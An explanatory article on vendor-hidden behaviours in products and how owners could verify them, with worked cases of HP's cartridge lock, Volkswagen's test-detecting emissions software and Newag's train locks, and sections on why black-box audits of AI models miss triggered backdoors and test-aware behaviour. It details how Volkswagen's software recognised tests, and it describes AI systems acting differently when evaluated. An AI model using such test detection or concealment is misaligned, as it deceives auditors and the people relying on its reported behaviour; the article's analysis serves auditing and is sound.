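# Vendor-hidden behaviours in AI products and how owners could verify them

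## What a vendor-hidden behaviour is and who can see it

In March 2016, HP reportedly sent new firmware, the software stored in a machine's controllers, to some of its OfficeJet printers. In September, those printers stopped accepting ink cartridges from other manufacturers. *Here's Why Activists Are Mad Over HP's Printer Lockdown* (Meyer, 2016) reports that more than 1,000 customers called a Dutch ink seller before HP confirmed that it had programmed the printers to reject those cartridges.

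A vendor-hidden behaviour is a response that a maker builds into a product, that some condition triggers, and that the maker does not reveal to the person affected. For example, Volkswagen's diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected a laboratory test, and some smartphones run faster during common benchmarks (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*). AI products give vendors several new places to put such behaviours and owners fewer ways to look for them. "Owner" here means whoever bought, licensed or deploys the product, including the customer of an AI service that runs on the vendor's computers.

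The definition has four parts. The trigger is the condition that sets off the behaviour, which in HP's printers was a date together with the wrong kind of cartridge. In a statement printed by SiliconANGLE (2016), HP described the targets as cartridges with cloned security chips and conceded that some had worked before. The response is what the product then does, which here was refusing to print. The gap is the difference between what the owner has reason to expect and what the owner gets. Concealment means that the vendor knows about the behaviour and does not tell the person who will run into it. HP's practice went on for years, and the Italian Competition Authority eventually fined the company over the concealment. According to the regulator's *HP fined 10 million Euros for misleading and aggressive commercial practices* (2020), buyers had no adequate warning when they paid and came to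 believe that their cartridges were empty or defective.

Two related terms differ in scope. MITRE's *CWE-912*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines "hidden functionality" as any function that the maker left undocumented and that users have no obvious way to reach. This includes games that programmers hide for fun and maintenance accounts with fixed passwords, which may not harm the owner until an attacker finds them. "Defeat device" is a narrower term from vehicle law for products that perform better under test than in use. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) extends the idea to AI.

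### Two kinds of disclosure

A vendor can disclose a behaviour in general, by stating in a published document that it exists, or in the instance, by letting the affected user know when it happens.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in early September 2025 that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Users later noticed that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of their chats. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", so users who didn't ask got no notice. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had first described the routing as a safeguard for acute distress, but Turley's statement covered any sensitive or emotional topic. One user's technical analysis suggested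 that harmless personal messages often triggered it too.

A buyer needs the general kind of disclosure before paying, while a user needs the other kind to judge the answer on the screen and to complain about it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that users can't report a false alarm if they don't know there was one. A general disclosure may also sit where few customers look. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic first revealed a hidden limit on the model in one paragraph of a 319-page document. A behaviour that the vendor has disclosed only in general therefore still counts as hidden from a user who encounters it unawares, though this is milder than saying nothing, because the document gives outsiders something to test.

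### What it is confused with

An ordinary bug is a fault that nobody intended. Kovařík and colleagues describe a mistyped sign that led GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to maximise inappropriate content. Bugs can also have triggers, such as a leap day or an unusual file name, so a repeatable failure is not necessarily deliberate.

A disclosed restriction may use the same mechanism as a hidden one. After the HP case, the Italian Competition Authority urged two other printer makers, Epson and Lexmark, to tell consumers whether their printers require original cartridges, but it did not ask them to remove the restriction. Once disclosed, the restriction is not hidden, even if buyers dislike it or choose another printer because of it.

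A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has coded or trained into a system and that appears only when its trigger is present. When an outsider plants one, for instance by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data, the vendor is also a victim and may ship the product without knowing about the backdoor.

The hardest case to separate is a behaviour that a model acquired in training without the vendor intending it. Kovařík and colleagues cite an old experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. To weed out fast replicators, the researchers measured replication rates in particular test episodes, but the organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. The behaviour had a trigger, a response and a large gap, though no human had designed it. A vendor that discovers something similar in its own model and ships it without disclosing it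 has concealed a defect. That may hurt the owner as much as a behaviour the vendor built deliberately, but it is a different accusation and needs different evidence.

All of these can look alike from the outside, because the owner sees only that the printer refuses the cartridge or the model writes poor code. Telling them apart requires knowing who put the behaviour there and what the vendor knew, and the evidence for both is mostly in the vendor's files. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in *HP Promises to Restore Printers’ Functionality, But Questions Remain* that most owners of the affected printers probably never learned why their printers had stopped working. The owner's position is worse with a language model, because answers vary between attempts and a single bad one is weak evidence. An owner who suspects a trigger can send the same request many times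 with and without it. A stable difference establishes the trigger, the response and probably the gap, but not that the vendor intended them. Establishing intent requires code, internal records or an admission, and in HP's case the evidence was an admission.

### Where it can sit in an AI product

An answer from an AI product passes through several layers, and a vendor can place a hidden behaviour in any of them.

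A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can make it respond in a new way to a chosen topic or name. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the vendor places before the user's text, usually hidden from the user. Adding a sentence there can change the product's behaviour for some or all customers without any training.

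A vendor may put a classifier, a smaller model that sorts requests, in front of the main model to send flagged requests to a fallback, usually a weaker model. This layer can turn one set of weights into two products. Anthropic released the same weights as Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra classifiers, and as Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, according to its *System Card* (2026). Outsiders may not know that such a layer exists. When OpenAI announced in 2025 that a router chose between models inside ChatGPT, William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that nobody outside could rule out a similar router in the earlier GPT-4.

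The application is the program through which the owner reaches the model, and part of it often runs on the owner's machine. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. A developer who read the code, alex000kim (2026), found a setting that asked Anthropic's server to add decoy tool descriptions to the system prompt, so that a rival recording the traffic to train a competing model would collect false data. The application sent the request only if four conditions held, one of which was a flag that Anthropic could switch remotely. This setting probably does not meet the definition, since alex000kim reports no loss to ordinary users and the gap may be missing. But it shows the limits of reading an application, because the code on the user's machine contained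 only the request, and Anthropic's server added the decoys.

The vendor can change any of this after the sale through the update channel. Owners can protect themselves by refusing updates, but EFF warned that people who distrust updates will also go without security fixes. A hosted service runs on the vendor's servers, so the owner can't refuse a change to the model and has no old copy to compare with the new one.

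Chips, the bottom layer, carry their own firmware and sometimes have functions that the designer never documented. MITRE gives the example of a device whose start-up code contained special access features meant only for the designer's failure analysis. Attackers copied the code off the device, worked out what the features did and used them to read and write its memory.

Who can inspect each layer depends mostly on whose computers the model runs on. The right-hand column below applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

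| Layer | Hosted by the vendor | Run by the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Vendor only; the owner sees answers | Owner can open, test and fine-tune them |
| System prompt | Vendor; the owner sees only what the owner wrote | Owner reads and writes all of it |
| Classifier and fallback | Vendor; the owner depends on notices | Owner, who installs whatever filters there are |
| Application | Owner can examine the part on the owner's machine; the vendor sees the rest | Owner, easily if the source code is available |
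| Update channel | Vendor; changes need no consent | Owner can compare versions and keep the old one |
| Chip | Vendor or its data-centre supplier | Owner can sometimes extract firmware; the circuits are mostly beyond reach |

A model sealed inside a car or an appliance falls between the columns, because the owner has the hardware but may not be able to read the model's files.

### Black-box and white-box access

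The usual terms for these degrees of access come from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the intermediate numbers the model computes, and the ability to fine-tune it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) puts source code, training data, deployment details and the vendor's own test results in a separate class called outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code as white-box. The separate class is useful here because someone who downloads an open-weight model has complete white-box access but usually none of the records that would reveal what the vendor intended.

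A customer of a hosted service has black-box access to the whole stack but cannot access the model separately. Casper and colleagues note that a tester with this access cannot study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. If requests on one topic get weak answers, the cause could be the weights, a line in the system prompt or a silent fallback, and the answers alone may not show which.

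A vendor that can recognise an auditor's account, or a well-known test question, can serve the auditor something different from what customers get. For hidden behaviours, black-box test results are therefore not guaranteed to match what the system does in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives that guarantee as one reason why black-box testing is the minimum every auditor should have.

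Testing also cannot reveal a behaviour whose trigger is missing from the tests, however many tests are run. An example from Kovařík and colleagues helps quantify this. Suppose a coding model is equally likely to be sound or bad, and a bad one writes insecure code at random in 1% of tasks. A bad model then passes 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, about 0.00004, so a clean result lowers the odds that the model is bad from even to less than 1 in 20,000. If instead the bad model writes insecure code only when it meets a trigger, and none of the tests contains that trigger, both a sound model and a bad one pass every test. The odds are then still even after 1,000 tests or a million.

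With firmware, an investigator can get round this by reading the code. HP's lock would amount to something like "if the date is past a set day and the cartridge is not ours, refuse to print". The manufacturer ships that instruction in machine code, which is laborious to translate back, but the condition is in one place and a person can read it. MITRE recommends running the product through live tests, recording which parts of the code never ran, and inspecting those parts closely, which can reveal a dormant trigger. Some parts of an AI product can, in principle, be inspected the same way. For example, the rule that sends a flagged request to a fallback is ordinary code, though in a hosted service it sits on the vendor's server.

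Weights are different, because an auditor can have the complete file and still not know whether it contains a trigger. In the simplest design, each unit of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total on if it exceeds a threshold. This is a kind of condition, but it has no label, and a large model has an enormous number of such units. A response like "write worse code for this customer" would normally arise from many units together, all of which also contribute to innocent answers. There is also no unused part to inspect, since largely the same numbers take part in every computation. Many large models use only some blocks of weights for each word, but these blocks don't correspond to readable conditions either.

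White-box access still helps a good deal. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with the weights can use fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities, and can compute which changes to an input would push the output towards a suspected response, where a black-box tester has to guess. These methods work best when the auditor already has some idea of the response to look for. To find the condition that triggers the response, researchers use interpretability, the study of what a model's internal computation represents. Ferrara rates it as the least mature of the detection methods for models of commercial size.

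## Volkswagen's emissions defeat device

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during official tests. That figure comes from *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a timeline by the Environmental Protection Agency, which approves new cars for sale. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage health and help form smog. The Congressional Research Service wrote that a reported 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

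The official test was easy to recognise because it was public and always the same. A technician puts the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still, and drives it through a fixed pattern of speeds. The US city test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km. A fixed pattern makes results comparable and fair to every manufacturer, but it also means manufacturers know exactly what the car's sensors will detect during a test.

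### How the software recognised a test

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed public account of the mechanism, based on a reading of the code itself. The code ran on the engine control unit, the computer that sets fuel injection and manages the exhaust systems. Bosch built the unit and wrote its software, and Volkswagen adapted the software to each model by filling in numerical settings. The software stored the result of its test detection in a single variable, 1 for a test and 0 for normal driving. Bosch's documents call this variable the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen.

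When the driver started the engine, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If the temperatures were between −50 and 140 °C and the pressure was above 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres, the software set the variable to 1. Almost every start met these conditions, so the car began nearly every drive in its clean mode and stayed in it until something ruled out a test.

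What usually ruled it out was distance. Once the car had passed a set speed, the software kept track of the elapsed time t and the distance covered d. For each test it held two curves in memory, giving the shortest and longest distance that a car following that test could have covered by time t. A drive remained compatible with a given test only as long as

shortest(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ longest(t).

If the drive left a stored test's band even once, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the drive. Once it had ruled out every stored test, it set the variable to 0 and the car changed to its road settings. The clean mode could also end a set time after the driver first pressed the accelerator past a threshold, or after a set number of engine revolutions.

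On a clear Los Angeles motorway, for example, a driver averaging 78 km/h covers the 17.8 km of the city test in under 14 minutes instead of 31, and so leaves its band early. A driver in slow traffic might happen to stay inside a band, and the car would then keep its emissions low for the whole trip. Mistaking a drive for a test in this way did Volkswagen little harm, whereas mistaking a test for a drive would have exposed the scheme. As Contag and colleagues point out, the detection could be crude as long as it never made the second mistake. General Motors had used a far cruder trigger in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests then took place with the air conditioning off, so the software let emissions rise whenever the driver turned it on.

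The steering-wheel check was a rare and late addition in the code that Contag and colleagues collected, although accounts of the scandal often give it a central part because nobody steers a car on rollers. The EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the steering wheel's position first among the inputs, ahead of speed, running time and air pressure. Contag and colleagues found the check in only four versions of the firmware, all from December 2014. Those versions held ten bands, up from five in 2007, and some of the newer bands were so loose that one of them fitted ten different official tests. For three of the bands, the software therefore added a second condition that ruled out a test if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second.

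DieselNet's summary of the US criminal charges suggests a reason for the refinement. Around 2012, hardware began to fail in some of the cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode on ordinary roads, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They then reversed the logic so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test, and they activated the steering check to make recognition more reliable. Volkswagen delivered the change to existing cars in a software update, which it presented as an improvement. The steering check may therefore have been more common in American cars than the firmware study suggests, because most of the firmware studied was for cars sold in Europe.

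### What the software changed

Many parts of the engine software read the variable, and each used it to choose between two sets of numbers. Volkswagen called the two sets "dyno calibration" and "road calibration", according to the notice quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*. The variable affected two subsystems according to a document from 2005, and ten according to documents from 2009.

Each of Volkswagen's methods for reducing nitrogen oxides increased fuel use or maintenance. Feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only about 50,000 miles in normal use, but the company had to guarantee 120,000. Some of the cars also had a trap that stores nitrogen oxides for 30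 to 300 seconds and then needs a burst of extra fuel to clear it. Others sprayed urea into the exhaust to break down the nitrogen oxides, and the more they sprayed, the sooner someone had to refill the tank. In road mode, the engine software could relax these measures, so the car used less fuel or needed less maintenance but polluted far more than its certificate allowed.

### The road tests

The researchers whose work exposed Volkswagen's defeat device were not looking for one. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a vehicle policy research group, wanted to know how diesels would perform in the United States, where the limits were stricter, so it hired a team at West Virginia University. The project award was about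 $69,000, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported on three cars, labelled A, B and C. A and B had the same 2.0-litre engine, but A had a nitrogen oxide trap and B used urea. C was heavier, with a 3.0-litre engine and urea. West Virginia University's news service, WVU Today, later confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two high emitters were Volkswagens. They were a Jetta and a Passat, and car C was a BMW X5.

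The team connected a portable gas analyser in each car to the exhaust pipe and drove five routes in California. One followed a motorway between Ontario and Los Angeles, three ran through the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and one climbed about 1,000 metres to Mount Baldy and came back. Cars A and B also went through the official test on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions as multiples of the legal limit, 0.043 grams per kilometre.

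| Route | Car A (Jetta) | Car B (Passat) | Car C (BMW X5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mount Baldy | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| San Diego | 34 | 16 | not driven |
| San Francisco | not driven | 19 | 1.2 |
| Official city test, on rollers | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |

Thompson and colleagues reported road emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit for car A and 5 to 20 times for car B. They also drove car B from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 km, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches with cruise control set at 120 km/h, emissions stayed below the limit, so the urea system evidently could work on the road, at least under an easy load.

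The same two cars passed comfortably in the laboratory, as the bottom row of the table shows, which made the results in the other rows hard to explain away. None of the cars had a fault code. The portable analyser agreed with CARB's equipment to within about 10% for nitrogen oxides, and the engines were warm at the start of each route, which should have made emissions lower than in a cold-start test. Some conditions did count against the cars. The instruments and passengers made A and B roughly 150 to 180 kg heavier than in the laboratory, and the mountain road was steep. Car A's particulate filter also cleaned itself during some runs, when the car emitted 19% to 97% more nitrogen oxides than in the repeat runs. These effects are too small to account for a factor of 15.

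A tougher laboratory test would not necessarily have caught the cars either. CARB also ran US06, an official test with fast driving and hard acceleration. When no filter cleaning was under way, car A's emissions exceeded the city-test limit by 58%, but car B's were 97% below it. Some of the firmware that Contag and colleagues later examined had a stored band for US06. To expose the software, a test had to depart from the stored bands, whether the driving was hard or gentle.

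### From the measurements to an admission

The May 2014 report offered several innocent explanations for why the two urea cars differed so much, including an undersized catalyst or a setting that saved urea. It accused no one and limited its conclusions to the three cars. Thiruvengadam said the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and CARB "carried the torch".

Over the following year, according to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen attributed the emissions to technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall to fix the problem. CARB tested recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road, found little improvement, and widened its tests to find the cause. None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The regulators then said they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it could explain the results.

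Volkswagen admitted on 3 September 2015 that the cars had a defeat device, according to CARB's *Defeat Device Screening* (2015). DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company told the agencies that three generations of the engine had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. On 18 September the EPA issued its notice of violation for the four-cylinder cars, and California sent the company its own compliance letter, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced.

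In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* lists the charges as conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. All three involve deceit, which tailpipe measurements could not have proved. The road tests established that the cars' emissions differed between testing and normal use, but the proof of intent came from the company.

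### Searching the firmware

Volkswagen's admission did not establish how the device worked or how many models had it. To find out, Contag and colleagues needed firmware, technical documents, and a way to search hundreds of firmware versions without reading each by hand.

The researchers got much of their material from car enthusiasts who modify engine software for more power. Tuning websites supplied firmware from 2009 and 2010, Bosch's descriptions of what each function did, and files that name locations in the code. Newer firmware, from 2012 to October 2016, came from a portal that Volkswagen runs for repair shops. They couldn't be certain the leaked documents were genuine, so they checked key parts against the code.

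Their search program, CurveDiff, relied on a feature that any device of this kind needs. To tell whether a drive fits a test, the software has to look up a shortest and a longest distance for the current time. CurveDiff therefore searched for pairs of look-ups that used the same input but different curves, and whose results were used together to check that a third value lay between them. It then extracted the two curves and compared them with the published speed patterns of official tests, after converting speeds into distances. A match is hard to explain innocently, because there is no mechanical reason for engine software to contain the outline of the US city test.

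The team ran the program on 963 firmware images (complete copies of a controller's software) and finished analysing 924, typically in under two minutes each. The program found the device in 406 of those (44%). At least one band was active in 333 of the 406. In the rest, Volkswagen had switched the detection off by filling the curves with values that no drive could satisfy. The program also confirmed in 247 images that the variable changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas. Some images with matching curves carried dates in 2016, months after the admission, though other conditions in the software may have kept the detection from having any effect.

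The 44% figure describes a collection of firmware, not a sample of cars on the road, so it does not estimate how many Volkswagens cheated. The method could also find only devices that compare a drive with stored curves. Contag and colleagues found no such curves in the Fiat 500X, a diesel with the same type of Bosch unit, but they found a timer by reading the documents and code themselves. For the first 1,600 seconds after a start, the car could clear its nitrogen oxide trap on a schedule that Bosch's document labels "homologation", the term for official approval. Standard tests are over by about then, and afterwards only the "real driving" schedule applied, which cleared the trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had stated publicly that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a test, which may be literally true of a timer.

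### What the law forbids

American law defines a defeat device by its effect. The starting point is the auxiliary emission control device, meaning any element of the design that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls accordingly. Most of these are legitimate. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective under conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The definition, which Contag and colleagues quote from the federal regulations, has four exceptions:

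- The official test substantially includes those conditions.
- The device is needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device operates only in emergency vehicles.

The definition does not mention intent or require the software to detect a test, so it could cover Fiat's timer as easily as Volkswagen's curves. Ferrara's proposal would adapt this definition to AI.

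A manufacturer applying for US approval must also list every auxiliary device, with the conditions it senses and a justification for it, according to ICCT's (2016) comparison of American and European rules. A carmaker that believes it needs an exception must therefore say so before the sale. An unlisted device is a violation even if an exception might have covered it, so regulators don't first have to disprove a claim that it protects the engine.

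The European definition, in Regulation 715/2007, is nearly the same. It covers any element of design that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter to alter the emission controls and makes them less effective in normal use. The exceptions are also close to the American ones. The first allows a device needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to keep the vehicle safe to drive. But ICCT noted that the two systems differed in how a maker obtained an exception and in the penalties for failing to declare a device. European carmakers could in practice exempt their own devices, and the EU began to require detailed declarations of them only in 2016.

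An article from the University of Michigan reports that Britain, Germany and France tested almost 150 diesel models on the road after the scandal. About 90% exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory, on average by a factor of more than six. Many manufacturers didn't deny having devices that reduced the emission controls, but maintained that the devices protected the engine and were therefore lawful.

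The EU Court of Justice rejected most of that defence in its judgment of 17 December 2020 in case C-693/18. It held that software which improves emission control when it detects an approval test is a defeat device, even if the car sometimes runs equally clean on the road. It also limited the engine-protection exception to preventing sudden and exceptional damage that creates a hazard while someone is driving, so preventing soot deposits and gradual wear does not qualify.

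The second step concerned the update Volkswagen had issued to remove the test detection from its European cars. The updated software recirculated exhaust gas fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. On 14 July 2022, in three Austrian cases (C-128/20, C-134/20 and C-145/20), the court held that this "thermal window" was also a defeat device, because cooler weather and higher roads are normal in Europe. A maker could justify such a device only if it averted an immediate danger and no other technical solution existed when the car was approved. Even then, a device that would have to operate for most of the year under normal conditions could not qualify, because the exception would apply more often than the ban.

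In March 2023, in case C-100/21, the Court of Justice held that buyers can claim compensation from the manufacturer under EU law. On 1 August 2025, in case C-666/23, it added that a manufacturer can't escape liability by pointing to the car's official approval. National courts may deduct the buyer's benefit from using the car and may cap compensation at 15% of the price, provided that the buyer still receives adequate compensation.

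On 26 May 2025, almost ten years after Volkswagen's admission, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four of the company's former managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced two to prison, one for four and a half years and one for two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. The verdicts were still open to appeal.

### What on-road testing changed

At the time of the West Virginia tests, neither the United States nor the EU required new passenger cars to pass a road test. Thompson and colleagues mention that a European working group was considering random speed patterns in the laboratory and road tests with portable instruments as remedies. ICCT (2014) combined the American data with European road measurements to study 15 diesel cars on 97 trips. All but one of the parties that supplied the European data were stakeholders in the working group.

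Since September 2017, the EU has required new models to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. The car carries an analyser for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, then 1.43 times from 2020, and 1.1 times for models approved under the latest version. Traffic and route vary between drives, so a manufacturer can't program a car to recognise the test from a stored speed curve. But the test has published temperature and altitude boundaries, and a device could in principle activate only outside them. The highest point of the Mount Baldy route, at 1,320 metres, is just above the European limit of 1,300.

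American regulators mainly made their laboratory tests less predictable. A week after the notice of violation, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might look for defeat devices by testing any car with additional driving patterns that resemble normal use, and cited an existing regulation that allowed this. CARB announced similar tests. Within weeks, CARB's unfamiliar patterns exposed the group's 3.0-litre diesels. According to the EPA's timeline, the agency issued a second notice on 2 November 2015 for cars that emitted up to nine times the limit, and Volkswagen then acknowledged that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had a defeat device.

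Unannounced tests are somewhat less fair than a fixed one because two cars may not face identical conditions, but this hardly mattered with gaps as large as Volkswagen's. The West Virginia team could find the gap without knowing about the trigger because nitrogen oxides can be measured at the exhaust pipe, the law set a limit on them, and Volkswagen's software had no stored curve for a drive up Mount Baldy. Even so, Volkswagen disputed what the measurements meant for almost 16 months and gave in only when regulators threatened to keep the next year's diesels off the market.

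## Software locks in Newag's trains

In 2022, the owner of a fleet of trains in Poland knew at once that something was wrong, because the trains would not move. Volkswagen's customers had little reason to suspect their cars, which drove normally.

The Polish manufacturer Newag delivered eleven Impuls 45WE electric trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia, in 2017. After a million kilometres each train needed an overhaul, in which a workshop takes it apart, sends components to their makers for checks and reassembles it. The warranty had run out, so the railway invited bids. Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), an independent workshop, offered to service all eleven for around $5.5 million, about $750,000 less than Newag's bid, according to *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), an article on the Polish security news site BadCyber.

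SPS reassembled the first train in spring 2022 and could not start it. In their later talk *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, the researchers Redford, q3k and MrTick describe what a driver saw. The computer reported that the train was ready, and the brakes released when the driver pushed the lever forward, but the speed display stayed at zero. The inverters, which feed current to the motors, were supplying no voltage. A second train would not start after its overhaul either. When SPS coupled a working Impuls to one of the trains that would not start, to tow it, the working train stopped too, and at the end of 2023 nobody yet knew why. Another workshop, in Szczecin, had the same trouble with an Impuls from a different operator.

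In April SPS asked Newag for an offer to get a train started. Newag studied data from the train's event recorder, replied on 26 May that someone had interfered with the software, and wanted the train brought to its plant in Nowy Sącz. SPS denied any interference. Newag said publicly that a "safety system" had blocked the trains. BadCyber reports that there is no mention of such a system in the maintenance manual, some 20,000 pages long, that Newag supplied and SPS had worked from.

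By then the railway had lost its six longest trains and was running a reduced timetable. Each day a train was delayed cost SPS more than $1,000 in penalties. Someone at the workshop typed "Polish hackers" into Google and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking contests.

### How the researchers worked

Three people took the job: Michał Kowalczyk (Redford), Sergiusz Bazański (q3k) and Jakub Stępniewicz (MrTick), who knew industrial automation. They had a train that would not run, two spare control computers and the computer manufacturer's software development kit. The kit could load new software onto a computer but could not copy the existing software off it. When they tried an older version of the software on one of the spares, that computer stopped responding. Eventually they found a debugging interface and copied the memory through it byte by byte.

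They got machine code for a type of processor common in cars. To read it, they had to decompile it, which means translating it back into something close to what a programmer wrote. They first had to improve Ghidra, a free program for decompiling, because it handled that processor poorly.

They also copied the memory of other trains, some that ran and some that should have run but didn't, and looked for differences. This was slow because almost every train had its own version of the software. Gradually they picked out values that the software had set in one train and left at zero in another. They could then test their guesses at a desk, because a computer taken out of its train would work for a short while before it detected that the rest of the train was missing. In that time, they could see whether it would switch on the inverters.

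About six weeks in, the railway decided to end SPS's contract and turn to Newag. With less than a day left, the researchers found a combination of values that seemed to work. Then a capacitor burned out in their last good computer, which they had to repair. One of them took the computer to the workshop by train and found one value they had forgotten to change. The Impuls moved at 8:42 on a morning in August 2022, less than an hour before the railway's managers arrived, and SPS kept the contract.

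### What was in the code

The team could now start a locked train but did not know what had locked it. Finding out took months of decompiling. They presented the results at a Polish security conference on 5 December 2023 and again in Germany at the end of that month. The table shows the conditions they reported.

| Trigger | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill | The train has not moved for a set number of days, such as 21 | Train will not start |
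| Place | The train has spent at least 10 days inside a listed workshop | Train will not start |
| Part | A component's serial number has changed | Train will not start |
| Distance | The train has covered a million kilometres | Train reports a breakdown |
| Date | 21 November 2021 or later, as apparently intended | Train reports a failed compressor |

No train had all of these. *Hacking a train* (Titterington, 2024), a summary of the German talk, reports that the standstill condition was the most common. A train in regular service rarely stands still for three weeks, but SPS's contract allowed 60 working days for each overhaul.

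The place condition used pairs of latitudes and longitudes to mark out seven rectangles on the map. One covered a site in Bydgoszcz that belongs to Pesa, a competing train maker, and others covered more workshops that could service trains. One covered Newag's own workshop, but there the code required an additional setting for the lock to take effect. The researchers assumed this was for testing.

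A programming mistake exposed the date condition. The code checked separately whether the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The train was due for servicing in November 2021, but it went in early and returned to service in January 2022. It ran normally then because January failed the month check. On 21 November 2022 all three checks succeeded. The train reported a compressor failure and would not raise its pantographs, the arms that collect current from the overhead line, although mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. Because of the same mistake, this train, number 31WE-015, locks twice a year, from 21 November until 1 December and from 21 December until 1 January (Woźniak, 2024, *Newag admits*).

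The researchers also found that an undocumented sequence of button presses, in the cab and on the computer's screen, released the part lock. After the media reported that SPS had got an Impuls running, a software update removed the sequence. One train contained a box labelled as a data converter and connected to a mobile-phone modem. The control computer sent it the status of the locks, and nothing stopped working when the team removed the box.

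BadCyber says the team examined 29 trains and found something outside the official operating instructions in 24 of them. Titterington reports 24 affected trains out of 30. Operators had mostly offered trains that already had problems, so neither figure estimates the share affected among all Impuls trains.

### Newag's position

The company denied the allegations the day after the first presentation. "Our software is clean," NEWAG (2023) wrote in Polish, adding that it had never built in anything that deliberately caused failures or limited who could service the trains. Its president, Zbigniew Konieczek, said that SPS had failed to deliver the overhauls and invented a conspiracy to escape penalties. He suggested that a competitor might have tampered with the software.

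Newag supported this by saying that it had not controlled the railway's trains for six years, that many people could reach them during maintenance, and that anyone able to copy the software could have altered it and loaded it back. It also said that it could not have changed the control software remotely, because the software had no network connection, and that a hacker cannot tell from code alone who wrote it.

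Newag set out its safety argument in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?"), which it calls a white book. It argued that makers develop and maintain the control software in passenger trains under a railway standard, EN 50128, and that unauthorised changes could affect the safety systems in ways nobody has checked. Newag therefore wanted every train the hackers had worked on withdrawn until a licensed company had verified it. It objected to the public talks as instructions for hacking trains, and it accused SPS of having earlier fitted wheels and brake discs that did not match the technical documentation. On the manual, Newag argued that maintenance instructions are only one of several kinds of documentation the law requires, and that overhauls at this level also need suitable software, which SPS had never tried to license.

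Newag also denied having a motive, arguing that servicing brings in about 5% of its revenue and that breakdowns damage the reputation for reliability that sells new trains. But a train that fails only after a competitor's overhaul mostly makes the competitor look bad. Newag's white book attributes the failures to a workshop that lacked the right competence.

### Testing the tampering claim

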